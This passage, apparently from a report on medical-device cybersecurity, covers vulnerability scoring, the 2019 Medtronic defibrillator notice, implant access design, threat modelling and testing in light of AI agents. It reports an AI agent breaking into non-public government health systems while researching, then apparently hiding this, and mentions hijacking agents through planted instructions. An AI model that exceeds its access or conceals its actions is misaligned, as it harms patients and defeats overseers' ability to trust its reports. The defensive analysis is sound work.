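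The scores also leave out how many patients a flaw could affect and whether an attack can be automated, both of which matter more as attacks become cheaper. Coley and Chase point out that a flaw in a pacemaker affects one patient per implant, while a flaw in a programmer might affect everyone whose pacemaker it adjusts. Version 2 of CVSS included a measure of how many systems were vulnerable and a measure of damage that included loss of life, but version 3 dropped both. Version 4.0 has new labels for safety and for whether an attacker could automate the whole process, but *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), explains that these labels do not change the score. According to SecurityWeek, version 4.0 also adds safety to the measures that users adjust for their own setting, so a hospital can take it into account.

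The rubric also omits combinations of flaws, since each score describes one flaw in isolation. FDA warns against using it for attacks that combine several flaws, because there is no accepted way to combine their scores. AISI's ranges measure an AI agent's ability to get through the long series of steps such attacks can require, so a list of individually moderate scores is weak evidence that a manufacturer's servers are safe. FDA also discourages companies from using the rubric to justify a new device's design, since it may distract reviewers from the design as a whole.

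### The defibrillator notice of March 2019

CISA's *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)* (2019) gives the missing authorisation check in Medtronic's defibrillators a score of 9.3 out of 10, which is in the "critical" band. On the day the flaw became public, however, FDA told patients and doctors to keep using the devices.

The score is less certain than it looks. *CVE-2019-6538*, an entry on the vulnerability-tracking site OpenCVE, shows that the score rose from 6.5 to 9.3 in May 2025. The lower score assumed that an attacker could alter data but not stop the device or affect anything beyond the vulnerable part. Under the version 3 formula, adding the ability to stop the device raises the score to 8.1, and then counting effects on a separate component raises it to 9.3. Both differences concern the consequences of an attack, which is where the two government bodies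 most often differed.

The score barely reflects how rarely an attacker would have an opportunity. CISA notes that outside clinic visits the implant's radio is on only for brief periods, but the attack is scored as low in complexity. If the scorers had rated it as high complexity because of the timing restriction, the score would have been 8.0, which is still high.

FDA was deciding whether patients would be safer if they stopped using the device or had it removed. It named two protections besides the need for an attacker to be nearby. Only clinic staff could start a radio session at the clinic, and activation times elsewhere varied between patients. FDA could not recommend switching off the radio, because the affected defibrillators had no such setting. It said the defibrillators did not need reprogramming or updating at that time.

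A rough calculation supports the FDA's advice against replacing the implants. The flaw affected up to 750,000 defibrillators, according to the Star Tribune's *750,000 Medtronic defibrillators vulnerable to hacking*. If surgeons had replaced all 750,000 and only 1% of the operations had caused a serious complication, about 7,500 patients would have been harmed, whereas there were no known attacks. Unplugging the home monitors would have avoided surgery but delayed the discovery of dangerous heart rhythms and device faults.

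The score and the advice are compatible. A score of 9.3 describes what a fully informed attacker in the right place at the right time could do, while FDA based its advice on comparing the chance of meeting such an attacker with the dangers of avoiding one. On the grid, this case is unclear because the worst possible harm is catastrophic but exploitability is low. The harm from the alternatives is a good reason to keep the device in use while the manufacturer works on a repair.

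Medtronic (2019) added the reassurance that harming a patient would take detailed knowledge of medical devices, wireless communication and the electrical behaviour of the heart. FDA did not list this need for skill among its protections, so an assessor who now gives skill no weight would have to revise Medtronic's argument but could keep FDA's.

The difference still matters for some patients, because the updates Medtronic released between January 2020 and June 2021 covered only some of the affected models. The other models depend on the original obstacles for as long as they stay in use, and a 2019 judgement about how many people had the necessary skill may not hold for that long.

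### Which obstacles AI agents weaken

Public notices usually mention that an attacker must be near the patient and act at the right time, and sometimes that the attack requires specialist skill. Assessors also rely on obstacles the notices often omit: the time and money an attack would take, the need for a device to study, and the lack of a motive. The AI tests are relevant to only some of these obstacles.

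| Obstacle | Do the AI test results weaken it? |
|---|---|
| Being near the patient | No, because the ranges had no implants or radio links |
| Timing | No direct evidence |
| Specialist skill | Yes for software and networks; untested for radio and heart treatment |
| Time and money | Yes, substantially |
| A device to study | Partly, where the flaw is in widely available software |
| Motive | No, though a cheaper attack needs a weaker motive |

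The need to be near the patient is the most robust obstacle to attacking an implant. Breaking into a distant network doesn't bring an agent any closer to the patient, and a person who has to be there risks being seen or caught. This need also limits the scale of an attack, because a person can be near only a few patients at a time. But it protects only the parts of the system that communicate over short distances, not a server that clinics reach over the internet.

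The times when an attacker can reach a device depend on its design, so a manufacturer can restrict them further. Medtronic says its updates shortened the periods when the radio was active. The pairing requirement in the 2022 insulin pump notice is a similar restriction. Neither protection relies on the attacker lacking knowledge.

Assessors need to divide specialist skill into parts. The evidence is strongest for finding software flaws and moving through networks, where agents now do work that used to require experts. Nobody has published a comparable test of whether an agent can help someone tamper with an implant's radio link or foresee the effect on a patient's heart, and such a test could be dangerous to publish. Assessors should not assume that these skills are still scarce just because no test has covered them.

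The evidence on cost is clearer. The Zero Energy runs and Forescout's search for flaws were both cheap, so cost now gives little protection to a weakness that once seemed too expensive to be worth attacking.

Even with AI, an attacker may have to get hold of a device to study it. But people don't need to buy an implant to study the software components that many products share.

Some flaws have been public for years, so a lack of motive probably explains much of the absence of known attacks. But during that period, the few people who did want to attack also needed skill and money.

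### How a rating moves when skill no longer counts

If an AI agent supplies the skill an attack requires, the remaining risk depends on what other obstacles are left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 200 people who wanted to exploit a weakness in an implant had the skill, and one in 50 could get close to the patient at the right time. If the two were independent, one in 10,000 could do both. Without the skill requirement, one in 50 could carry out the attack. For a server that anyone can reach over the internet, the share would rise from one in 200 to everyone who wanted to attack it. Both risks become 200 times as large, but an attacker still has to get close to the patient to exploit the implant.

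On the example grid, general classes of weakness would move like this:

| Weakness | Worst harm | Exploitability if skill counts | Exploitability if it does not | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant radio link, active briefly and only at close range | Catastrophic | Low | Low | Stays unclear |
| Implant radio link, always active but only at close range | Catastrophic | Low | Medium | Unclear to uncontrolled |
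| Internet-facing server whose data guide treatment | Serious | Low | High | Controlled to uncontrolled |
| Read-only home monitor that an attacker must hold | Serious | Low | Low | Stays controlled |

The server's rating rises the most, even though the worst harm from an attack on it is less severe than death. Before AI agents, a company could reasonably have ranked it below both radio links. It should now be the most urgent of the four, especially since one server may hold the data of thousands of patients and the grid leaves out the number of patients affected.

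AI providers' safeguards still stop many people from using the strongest models for attacks, which is a reason to expect some delay. But the safeguards are a poor reason to give a device a lower rating, because the manufacturer doesn't control them and a heart implant will outlast any lead that closed models have over open-weight ones.

A manufacturer can rate each weakness twice, once treating the scarcity of skilled attackers as lowering the risk and once ignoring it, without settling how much that scarcity matters today. If the ratings match, the manufacturer can record that and move on. If they differ, the device depends on attackers' lack of skill, and the manufacturer can add a protection that does not. FDA's guidance supports this approach, since FDA tells manufacturers to assess the future impact of vulnerabilities that do not seem to pose a risk of patient harm now.

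### An attacker's tool, a runaway agent and a hospital's own agent

The ratings above assume that a person uses an agent to carry out an attack. The person has the motive and, if necessary, goes near the patient, while the agent provides skill and labour. FDA's method covers this case without any change.

An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody wants an attack, as in AISI's July 2026 incident. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, cites another case, reported by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. An OpenAI agent researching public health spending in Australia that summer broke into non-public parts of a government network that held information about the country's universal health programme, and it appeared to try to hide what it had done.

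An AI agent's lack of a motive to harm patients gives no protection, because an agent may break into a system to finish its task. The need to be near the patient gives much more protection, because a software agent has no body and would normally have no radio in range. The systems at risk are therefore servers, portals and company networks, and interrupted service or corrupted data is more likely than a deliberate change to someone's treatment.

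FDA's definitions already cover such an event. FDA defines an exploit as a threat exercising a vulnerability "accidently or intentionally", and a threat can be any circumstance or event that might do damage. An assessor who lists only criminals and hostile governments as threats is using a narrower definition than the guidance does.

A hospital's own agent may not need to exploit any technical flaw to do harm, because the hospital has given it access. According to Bettelheim, agents with broad access to records and other systems could remove information, change passwords or alter doctors' orders. An outsider could also take control of an agent by planting instructions in material it reads.

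Bettelheim reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. Of the respondents, 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. Among the organisations, 28% used agents regularly and another 44% were testing them. 88% of respondents expected agents to work with at least some autonomy.

These figures probably overstate the number of unapproved agents. The question also covered "AI tools", so a doctor who used an ordinary chatbot without permission might count. The 72% is a share of respondents, not of hospitals or their tools. Imprivata also sells security products and benefits if hospitals worry about the problem. Even if the true figure is half as large, many hospitals could not give a device manufacturer a complete list of the software with access to their systems.

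Mistakes of this kind have already exposed patient data. In 2024, an automated note-taking tool joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The tool had a valid invitation and worked as designed, with no attacker involved.

The survey did not cover implants, and there is no public evidence that a hospital has let an AI agent operate an implant programmer. An agent with access to a clinic portal could not normally change how a heart implant treats the patient. But it could change alerts or schedules, or file a report where no doctor would see it, and the patient could then miss treatment for a rhythm problem. Missing that treatment would usually count as a serious harm on the grid.

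The manufacturer cannot rate this risk alone because it does not know what permissions the hospital has granted. FDA's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in internal controls and human behaviour, so a clinic can apply the same two estimates to its own agents. To estimate exploitability, it would ask what the agent is allowed to do and who can influence its instructions. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, suggests giving an agent access only for a specified task and time. That would also limit the damage if someone took control of the agent.

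### Whether the whole sector's risk has changed

Health-ISAC, through which health companies share information about security threats, worked with Quest Diagnostics, a medical laboratory company, to examine what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview meant for health care. Health-ISAC's May 2026 bulletin, *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications*, describes a "systemic shift in risk" because the model lets non-experts carry out complex attacks. The two organisations expected Chinese companies to match the model within six to twelve months and similar tools to spread across the internet by mid-to-late 2026.

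The forecast has held up fairly well. Based on the gap AISI measured between open-weight and closed models, an open equivalent of April's Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in November also fits the forecast, although those attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. The barrier to attack has fallen, as the bulletin predicted, but there is little sign so far of amateurs carrying out complex new attacks.

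There is less evidence of a shift in risk to patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic's Mythos could amplify healthcare cyberattacks*, the white paper describes flaws that the model found in major operating systems and browsers, and people with little security training who used it to produce working attacks overnight. These findings concern exploitability and don't measure how severely patients would be harmed, so on FDA's grid they move a weakness up a row for exploitability but leave its severity column unchanged. The findings are relevant to hospitals, which run those operating systems and browsers, but pacemakers don't run either.

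Hospital security chiefs have reached a more moderate version of the same conclusion. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Scott Dresen of Corewell Health, a Michigan hospital group, argues that such models shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation and make sophisticated attacks easier, but create no entirely new risks. His view fits the evidence from late 2026 better than a claim that everything has changed. Dresen assumes that many people will eventually have these abilities, so Corewell plans to withstand and recover from attacks as well as prevent them.

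The opposing view, which Daniel Bardenstein put forward after the 2026 attacks on device makers, is that attackers are after the companies and have little interest in the devices. The record supports this view of what attackers target, but it is much less reassuring about the risk to patients, because some treatments now depend on the companies' servers.

A ransomware attack on the cloud services of Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment, affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities, according to *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, a MITRE paper (Chase, Coley and colleagues, 2026). The attackers did not have to tamper with any treatment machines. Boston Scientific's implants, by contrast, kept working through the company's August outage because they do not need a server to treat the patient.

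How much an attack on a company affects its patients therefore depends on how much of their treatment runs on the company's computers. Chase and colleagues write that some devices are coming to depend on cloud services to work at all. They also warn that an intruder who altered software during development could, without going near a patient, put the change into every device that received the software. No public evidence suggests that this has happened to an implant.

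The two views conflict mainly over where to spend money. If companies are the main target, a manufacturer should protect its servers, its software development systems and its ability to keep supplying hospitals. If AI has raised the risk everywhere, it should review the implants as well. Ratings that don't count the scarcity of skilled attackers as protection would put the servers and development systems first, because attackers don't need to be nearby and one successful attack could affect many patients. Implants protected only by the skill needed to attack them should come next, ahead of those that an attacker could reach only briefly and from close by.

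A quick response is also most realistic for servers. Jefferson Health, a hospital group in Philadelphia, is preparing to install some software patches the day they arrive, and the head of IT at University Hospitals in Cleveland expects that nightly changes may become normal. A defibrillator may not get its patch until the patient's next clinic visit, which could be months away, so its rating has to stay valid at least until then.

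## Designing and testing implants to resist attack

The security of an implant designed now can't depend on attackers lacking skill or not knowing how the device works. Manufacturers have often kept their radio protocols secret and relied on that secrecy for security. Siddiqi, Doerr and Strydis (2020), in *IMDfence*, blame this practice for several successful attacks by researchers who had no inside information. The usual alternative is a design that stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, because only the cryptographic key is secret. This is unusually hard to do for implants, because the person who most urgently needs access may be a doctor without the key.

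### How an emergency doctor gets in

Restricting access to an implant need not interfere with ordinary care, because the clinic that follows the patient and the patient's own equipment can both hold a key. But if the patient collapses out of town, the clinicians who respond may not have one. *A Secure Proxy-based Access Control Scheme for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) requires that any qualified clinician be able to get access in an emergency, and that the implant decide whether to grant it without the patient's help or an internet connection. Siddiqi and colleagues add that an attacker must not be able to trigger the emergency mode. They also note that paramedics rarely know who made a patient's implant, and that an ambulance can't carry every manufacturer's programmer. In their view, no implant on sale in 2020 offered true emergency access.

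Most heart devices have a crude bedside override that works without a programmer, but a stranger who gets close enough to the patient can also use it.

A lock that keeps attackers out of an implant can also cause deaths by keeping doctors out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one patient in 100 needs urgent access each year from a doctor they have never met, that the lock wrongly refuses one such doctor in 100, and that one refusal in ten is fatal. Among a million patients, the lock would cause ten deaths a year. No deaths from attacks are known. Designers therefore have to measure wrongful refusals as carefully as resistance to intruders.

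Researchers have proposed several ways to manage the conflict:

| Approach | Opens for an unfamiliar doctor | Needs a connection | Who could still get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only at very close range | Yes | No | A stranger who gets close enough |
| Key that the patient carries | If the doctor finds it | No | Whoever steals or copies the key |
| Keys from a hospital network | If the network recognises the doctor | Usually | An intruder on the network |
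| External guard device | Yes, once someone removes it | No | Whoever can make the guard seem absent |
| Alert to the patient | Yes | No | Anyone, though the patient may notice |

Close-range access relies on the patient noticing anyone who stays near enough for long enough to gain access. An attacker that close would also have simpler ways to do harm. The implant can use a signal too weak to travel far, which uses little energy. Alternatively, the implant and the programmer can each measure the patient's heartbeat and connect only if the measurements match, which takes more work from the implant. This suits pacemakers, which sense the heart anyway, but Siddiqi and colleagues point out that a nerve stimulator would need significant changes to do it.

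Being close to an implant doesn't prove who someone is. *e-SAFE* (2018) raises this objection to schemes that create temporary keys by proximity, and *POKs Based Secure and Energy-Efficient Access Control for Implantable Medical Devices* (2018) adds that a rule based on touch can't give a nurse and a surgeon different permissions. Such a rule is also hard to combine with remote monitoring, because the bedside unit reads the implant while the patient sleeps. A manufacturer that wants close-range protection for changes to treatment therefore has to write a separate rule for routine reading.

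Storing the key on a bracelet or card is the simplest scheme and uses almost none of the implant's battery power, but it fails if the patient leaves the bracelet or card at home. Some versions use the patient's phone instead. The patient then has to carry the phone everywhere, and a doctor treating an unconscious stranger may have no way to unlock it.

A server on the hospital network can authenticate the clinician and issue temporary access. The server and the programmer do most of the computing, and the hospital can cancel a lost card at once. But the system must already have a record of the clinician. Siddiqi and colleagues describe one scheme that requires paramedics to register in advance with the implant's manufacturer, and another whose server keeps a list of approved physicians for each patient. Both schemes would fail for a patient who fell ill abroad.

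Emergency access that depends on a network could also fail during an outage. In August 2026, an outage at Boston Scientific stopped clinics from enrolling new patients in remote monitoring for two weeks. Emergency access might have failed too, had it relied on the same systems. A server that can open every implant would also be the most attractive target in the system.

An external guard is a wearable device that checks each request before the implant responds. It has its own rechargeable battery, so it can do the heavy computing. In an emergency, the doctor takes the guard off the patient, which gives open access to the implant. *e-SAFE* warns that an attacker could get the same access by deceiving the implant into treating the guard as missing. Patients would also lose their protection if they forgot to charge the guard.

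An implant can alert the patient when someone tries to connect to it, though the alert does not block the connection. Researchers who studied a defibrillator in 2008 suggested an audible alert that would draw its power from the incoming radio signal. Alerts do not help a patient who is asleep under a thick duvet, hard of hearing or already unconscious, and too many false alarms would teach people to ignore them. Because an alert never keeps a doctor out, a manufacturer can add one to any other security scheme without making emergencies more dangerous.

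Battery drain is a weaker objection to securing implants than manufacturers once assumed. Siddiqi and colleagues designed a full security protocol that identifies users and gives them different powers. In emergencies, it drops some services instead of refusing access. They estimated that it would raise an implant's total energy use by less than 7%, add under 14 milliseconds of delay and take up less than 9 kilobytes of extra memory. At 7%, a battery that would have lasted ten years would last about nine years and four months. These are the designers' own estimates, and a real product would need its own measurements.

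Refusing an access request also uses energy because the implant's radio and processor have to handle it. An attacker could therefore drain the battery by sending repeated requests, even if the implant refuses them all. Several research designs address this by powering the first check with energy from the requester's radio signal, so the implant uses its battery to communicate only with devices that have passed.

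No single approach meets all the requirements, so a sensible design combines several, depending on what each person needs to do. Siddiqi and colleagues would let nurses, patients and relatives read data, let physicians and paramedics change treatment, and let only technicians install software. An emergency doctor rarely needs to install software, so emergency access need not allow it. A manufacturer could also limit emergency access to reading data and choosing among a few preset modes. But a setting that is harmless for one patient may be the wrong treatment for another, and an emergency doctor may need full control to correct it.

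### Protections inside the device

Missing authentication was the most common weakness in the public record, and the remedy is well understood. The implant sends the programmer a random number, and the programmer returns an answer that only the holder of the right key could calculate. The number changes every time, so an attacker can't gain access by replaying a recording of an old session. The programmer should check the implant in the same way, or a fake device could send the doctor false readings. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading the data.

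Managing cryptographic keys is the difficult part. Each implant should have its own key, because if every device of a model shares one, anyone who extracts it from a discarded implant can gain access to all of them. Public-key cryptography avoids some of this difficulty, since a device can check another party's identity without holding that party's secret. But Siddiqi and colleagues note that an implant has no internet connection through which to check whether a programmer's credentials have been cancelled, and too little memory to store credentials for every programmer in the world. They therefore use equipment outside the body to do part of the checking.

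Signed updates address weak update checks, such as those in the Medtronic programmers in 2018. The manufacturer signs new software with a secret key, and the device rejects anything without a valid signature, even if an intruder controls the network that delivered it. This protection depends on the signing system, because an intruder who changed the software before it was signed would get the manufacturer's signature on the change. The manufacturer should therefore keep the signing system well away from its email and sales software.

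Hard limits work even after every other protection has failed. A small, separate part of the device blocks any insulin delivery above a set hourly amount, or any pacing or stimulation outside a set range, whoever gave the order. This guards against intruders, false sensor readings and clinicians' typing mistakes. But a single factory limit has to be loose enough for every patient. If one person normally needs 20 units of insulin a day and another needs 100, a limit high enough for the second is at least five times what the first needs. Clinicians can set a tighter limit for each patient, provided that changing the limit requires stronger permission than changing the dose.

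An upper limit also doesn't protect a patient whose treatment stops, as when a defibrillator fails to deliver a shock. A required minimum would help here. For instance, the device could return to the patient's last approved settings if someone switched off its treatment and nobody confirmed the change within a certain time. Surgeons switch off defibrillators on purpose during some operations, so the design has to allow for that.

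Separating treatment from communication limits the damage from flaws in shared software. If the radio has its own processor, or a strictly isolated share of one, a fault like SweynTooth may stop the device communicating without stopping the heartbeat. The US Department of Homeland Security gave Adventium Labs, a Minnesota company, $2.2 million in 2016 to develop software that would let medical devices separate their functions, according to Citeline's *US Homeland Security-Funded Project Aims To Solve Medtech Cybersecurity Problem*. A second processor takes up space and power, which are both limited in an implant the size of a large coin. The benefit is clearest in cases like the Norwegian students' 2026 work on a Biotronik pacemaker, because the separation would determine how much of the device a person running their own code could control.

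Investigators looking into a sudden death could use an implant's log to see who last connected to it and what they changed. A hidden attack would be more likely to come to light if the device sent its log to the clinic, or if nobody could erase the log by radio. Such a log would also help settle ordinary disputes about mistakes. Siddiqi and colleagues want each entry to carry a digital signature so that a clinician can't later deny having made a change, but they concede that the owner of a card can always claim that somebody stole it or that malicious software used it.

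The last standard protection is the ability to work without a connection. Pacemakers can already do this. Automated insulin systems need a planned fallback, such as returning to a preset rate when the glucose sensor stops sending readings. If a device can run safely on its own, its manufacturer and clinics can also respond to a newly found flaw by cutting the connection without stopping treatment.

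### Threat modelling

Threat modelling helps engineers decide where to put protections. They work out, preferably before the design is final, who could interfere with a system, at what point and with what effect on the patient. FDA points manufacturers to the *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (November 2021), which it funded. The playbook is organised around four questions, and the example of an automated insulin pump shows how a team answers each.

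The team first establishes what it is working on by drawing every part of the system and every flow of data. It marks the trust boundaries, where data pass from one party's control to another's. For the pump, these lie between the sensor and the pump, the pump and the phone, the phone and the company's servers, and the servers and the clinic. Cloud services are harder to draw, and Chase and colleagues recommend listing all the rented components in the SBOM, down to the virtual machines, and recording who manages each layer. Drawings often leave out rare events such as a patient's enrolment, the step that failed in Boston Scientific's August outage.

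Then the team asks what can go wrong. One method is to check at each boundary whether someone could read, alter or block data, pose as a legitimate sender, or gain powers they should not have. Mitra and colleagues prefer to start from the harm and work backwards. The pump must never give insulin when glucose is already low. It might do so because an attacker ordered it to, or because it received a falsely high reading and responded as designed, even though nobody had broken into the pump.

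Working backwards is especially useful for pumps because their parts now come from different companies. Of seven automated insulin systems that Mitra and colleagues list, five include components that FDA has designated as able to work with other makers' products. A pump manufacturer that models only its own equipment would miss attacks that come through another company's sensor. In an earlier analysis of 15 medical devices that use machine learning, the same group judged 11 to be open to false data of this kind. They based this on the designs and on known flaws in connected equipment, so the result is useful for deciding where to look but is weak evidence of how easy an attack would be.

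The third question is how to respond to each threat. To guard against false readings, the pump could reject readings that change faster than glucose can in a human body, cap the total dose, and return to its preset rate if readings look implausible. The team records which protection addresses each threat and who accepts the remaining risk. A protection that would fail against a skilled attacker needs a second one as backup.

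Finally, the team asks whether it did a good job. It tests the protections, and repeats the exercise when the design changes or attackers gain new abilities, as they did several times in 2026. Many manufacturers have been slow to start. Mitra and colleagues read the public summaries of FDA-reviewed machine-learning devices and found that more than 65% gave no security assessment method or an inadequate one. Until 2014, none mentioned a security assessment. The summaries are short, and companies may have done work they did not publish, so the true share of devices without an adequate assessment is probably lower.

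Chase and colleagues apply the same approach to three technologies that older threat models tend to miss. The main new risk with cloud services is dependence on the provider. Providers are not regulated as medical companies are, and a manufacturer can test a provider's systems only within the provider's rules. Chase and colleagues suggest running the service from several regions, keeping backups elsewhere and designing the device to keep working on locally stored data. Extra regions protect against a failed data centre, but probably not against an intruder whose stolen login works in all of them.

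Machine learning makes an implant's behaviour harder to check. An attacker who corrupts the training data can make a product faulty without touching any device. Some models also give different answers to the same input, so engineers may be unable to reproduce an error. Chase and colleagues distinguish "locked" models, which stop learning before release, from adaptive ones, which keep learning in use. An adaptive insulin system might fit its wearer better, but it could also learn from false readings, and nobody would have tested the version the patient ends up with. For a device that controls treatment, a locked model within hard limits is the safer starting point. Chase and colleagues also warn that code written by AI may contain unusual bugs that existing tools miss. Their interviews with manufacturers did not cover how common such code is, and this gap is becoming more important.

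The third technology, post-quantum cryptography, is a defence against quantum computers powerful enough to break the public-key cryptography now widely used. The usual worry for hospital records is that attackers will collect encrypted data today and decrypt them later. Forged updates are a worse risk for implants, because anyone who could forge the manufacturer's signature could install software that the device would accept as genuine. The replacement algorithms exist, but they may need more memory and longer messages, and therefore more power. Chase and colleagues doubt that anyone would operate on a patient solely to replace cryptography that can't be changed without physical access to the implant.

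Update signatures are a good place to begin the change, because a device checks one only a few times in its life, so even a check that used much more energy would hardly affect the battery. Routine messages and old equipment are harder problems. A new implant keeps the old weakness for as long as it has to accept a clinic's ten-year-old programmer.

### Penetration testing

In a penetration test, people with permission try to break into a device. Censinet's *Medical Device Penetration Testing Guide 2026*, from a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals, lists this as one of four kinds of test in FDA guidance. The others check whether each protection works as specified, whether it stops the threat it was meant to stop, and whether the device has known flaws. Penetration testers look for problems the engineers overlooked, which the other three tests cannot find.

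The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership of US agencies and manufacturers, published the first shared method for penetration testing of medical devices in June 2026. *Validating Medical Device Cybersecurity Through Penetration Testing* covers deciding which parts and threats to include, choosing qualified and independent testers, running the test, deciding what to do about each finding, and reporting to regulators and customers. Until then, according to MDIC, companies had a mix of methods from different suppliers that were hard to compare. FDA staff took part in the work, but the document is not FDA guidance.

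MDIC's *Medical Device Penetration Testing* page lists the working group's members, including Medtronic, Abbott, Boston Scientific and MedSec, which found the St. Jude flaws in 2016.

How much the testers know at the start affects what a result means. Participants at a forum hosted by the University of Minnesota for device makers, hospitals and insurers distinguished three kinds of test. In a black-box test, the testers know nothing about the design or code, like an outside attacker. In a white-box test they have full access to both, and in a grey-box test they have partial knowledge.

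A black-box test is realistic, but its results become outdated. If testers spend two weeks on a pacemaker and fail to break in, the manufacturer has learned that two weeks of that team's skill were not enough, and AI agents are making that much skill easier to obtain. A white-box test comes closer to the assumption in MITRE's scoring rubric that the attacker already knows the product completely, and testers spend less time rediscovering what the engineers could have told them. For a device that will stay in the body for a decade, most of the testing budget should go to white-box tests.

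Even a good test can miss flaws. If a device has ten flaws and testers have an 80% chance of finding each one, they will find all ten only about 11% of the time. A clean report therefore does not prove that the design has no flaws. It makes sense to repeat tests after release, both because earlier tests may have missed flaws and because AI agents are improving quickly.

Testers of implants work on the bench with a simulated heart or body, never on a device that is treating someone. They should also test whether the emergency route works for legitimate users. A manufacturer could give the implant's programming device to emergency doctors who have never seen it, time them, and count how many get in. This would measure wrongful refusals, which a conventional penetration test does not.

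### Automated analysis and the Contec monitors

People can't test everything by hand, and older devices may have no engineers left who know them. The best-documented case of automated tools finding a serious flaw in a medical device involves a bedside monitor, not an implant. FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (30 January 2025) warned hospitals and home users about monitors that display heartbeat, blood pressure and temperature. The Chinese company Contec made them, and another company sold some of them under its own name.

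FDA described three problems with the monitor. An unauthorised person could take control of it remotely or make it malfunction. Its software contained a "backdoor", a hidden function that could let outsiders get around the security controls. Once connected to the internet, the monitor collected patients' data and sent them outside the hospital. Someone could also have exploited every vulnerable monitor on a network at the same time. FDA knew of no injuries or incidents. It told people whose monitoring depended on the internet connection to unplug the monitor and find another.

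FDA's notice does not say who found the Contec vulnerabilities. TechTarget reported that an anonymous researcher had told CISA. STR, an American research company, has since stated in *AMdP* that its automated system for analysing firmware, the software built into a device, enabled the discovery and so led to the notice. Both accounts could be true, since somebody using STR's tools could have reported anonymously. ARPA-H's *AMdP* page confirms that the US government's health research agency funded the project, but it describes only the project's goals, so the claim about Contec rests on STR's word.

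Thomas Sherman, who leads the project, argues that manual analysis can't keep up with the more than 30 million old medical devices in American health facilities, which have an average of 6.2 vulnerabilities each. Multiplying those figures gives about 186 million, which overstates the analysis required because thousands of identical monitors share the same flaws. Someone has to find each flaw only once, but may have to install the repair on every monitor.

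STR's partner Aarno Labs then used its own software to check Contec's repair mathematically and shared the result with Contec and regulators, according to CIO Influence's *Next Generation Cybersecurity Tools Accelerate Discovery and Remediation*. Ordinary testing tries a limited set of cases, but this method covers every case that its model of the software can represent. Customers and regulators usually have to take the manufacturer's word that an update works, so an independent check like this could be valuable for implants, whose updates carry a small risk for every patient.

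The patch that FDA announced in July 2025, five months after the warning, removes all networking from the monitors, so staff can only read them at the bedside. This closes the security hole but also removes a function that some buyers wanted. A hospital can use another monitor instead, but pacemaker patients could not replace remote monitoring so easily. Designers therefore need a way to repair an implant's connection without removing the connection altogether.

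ARPA-H has committed up to $43 million to UPGRADE, a programme to automate the defence of hospital equipment (ARPA-H, *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*). One of its teams will build software copies of medical devices and run them in a simulated hospital (Vanderbilt, 2026). Engineers could test a patch there and estimate its effect on care before anyone installs it on a working ward. An implant maker could similarly test an update on simulated patients, including those who depend on constant pacing.

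### Using AI agents for defence

Manufacturers can use AI agents to attack their own systems before real attackers do. AISI did this to its own research platform and described the results in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. Over two weeks, staff used several models to test a copy of the platform that held no real data. They assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

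The tests used three methods. The easiest to set up was a commercial coding tool that read the source code and reported problems. In another, an agent worked by itself inside the copied system. In the third, a security researcher steered the model and approved each action.

Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many were wrong. Some described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that another protection already solved. Only the most experienced engineers could tell these from real flaws, so this method took the most human time, although it had looked the cheapest. The other two methods both found a real, previously unknown flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' data in five steps. AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used less than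 £1,000 of computing.

The defenders' basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of its aggressive behaviour as abnormal. A manufacturer could run the same exercise on its clinic portal to see which alarms fail to go off.

The exercise covered only one organisation's cloud platform, and nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. But a device maker's servers might contain the type of flaw they found, and the exercise costs very little compared with a breach. It needs to run on a sealed copy of the system, to avoid a repeat of AISI's July 2026 incident.

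Finding software flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in critical software by May 2026. Engineers have to write, test and release a fix for each one. This favours searching for flaws before an implant goes on sale, when its manufacturer can correct them with an ordinary code change. Afterwards, the same correction may require a clinic visit for each patient. The manufacturer also has the source code, which attackers have to work without, so it starts well ahead if it searches with the same tools.

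### Machine-checked proofs

Testing can find flaws but can't show that none are left, which is the aim of formal verification. An engineer writes down precisely what a program must or must not do, constructs a mathematical proof that it always behaves that way, and has a computer check every step. This used to be so slow that few projects attempted it. Proving that seL4, a small operating-system core, was correct took 20 person-years.

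In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude models, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proof. According to *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026), the proofs run to about a billion lines, or roughly eight million per library. No person will read them, but a program checks them, so people can trust a proof that an AI model wrote.

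EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 places where existing tests feed data into the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program finishes normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a computer running Linux on a RISC-V processor, a chip design that is comparatively easy to model.

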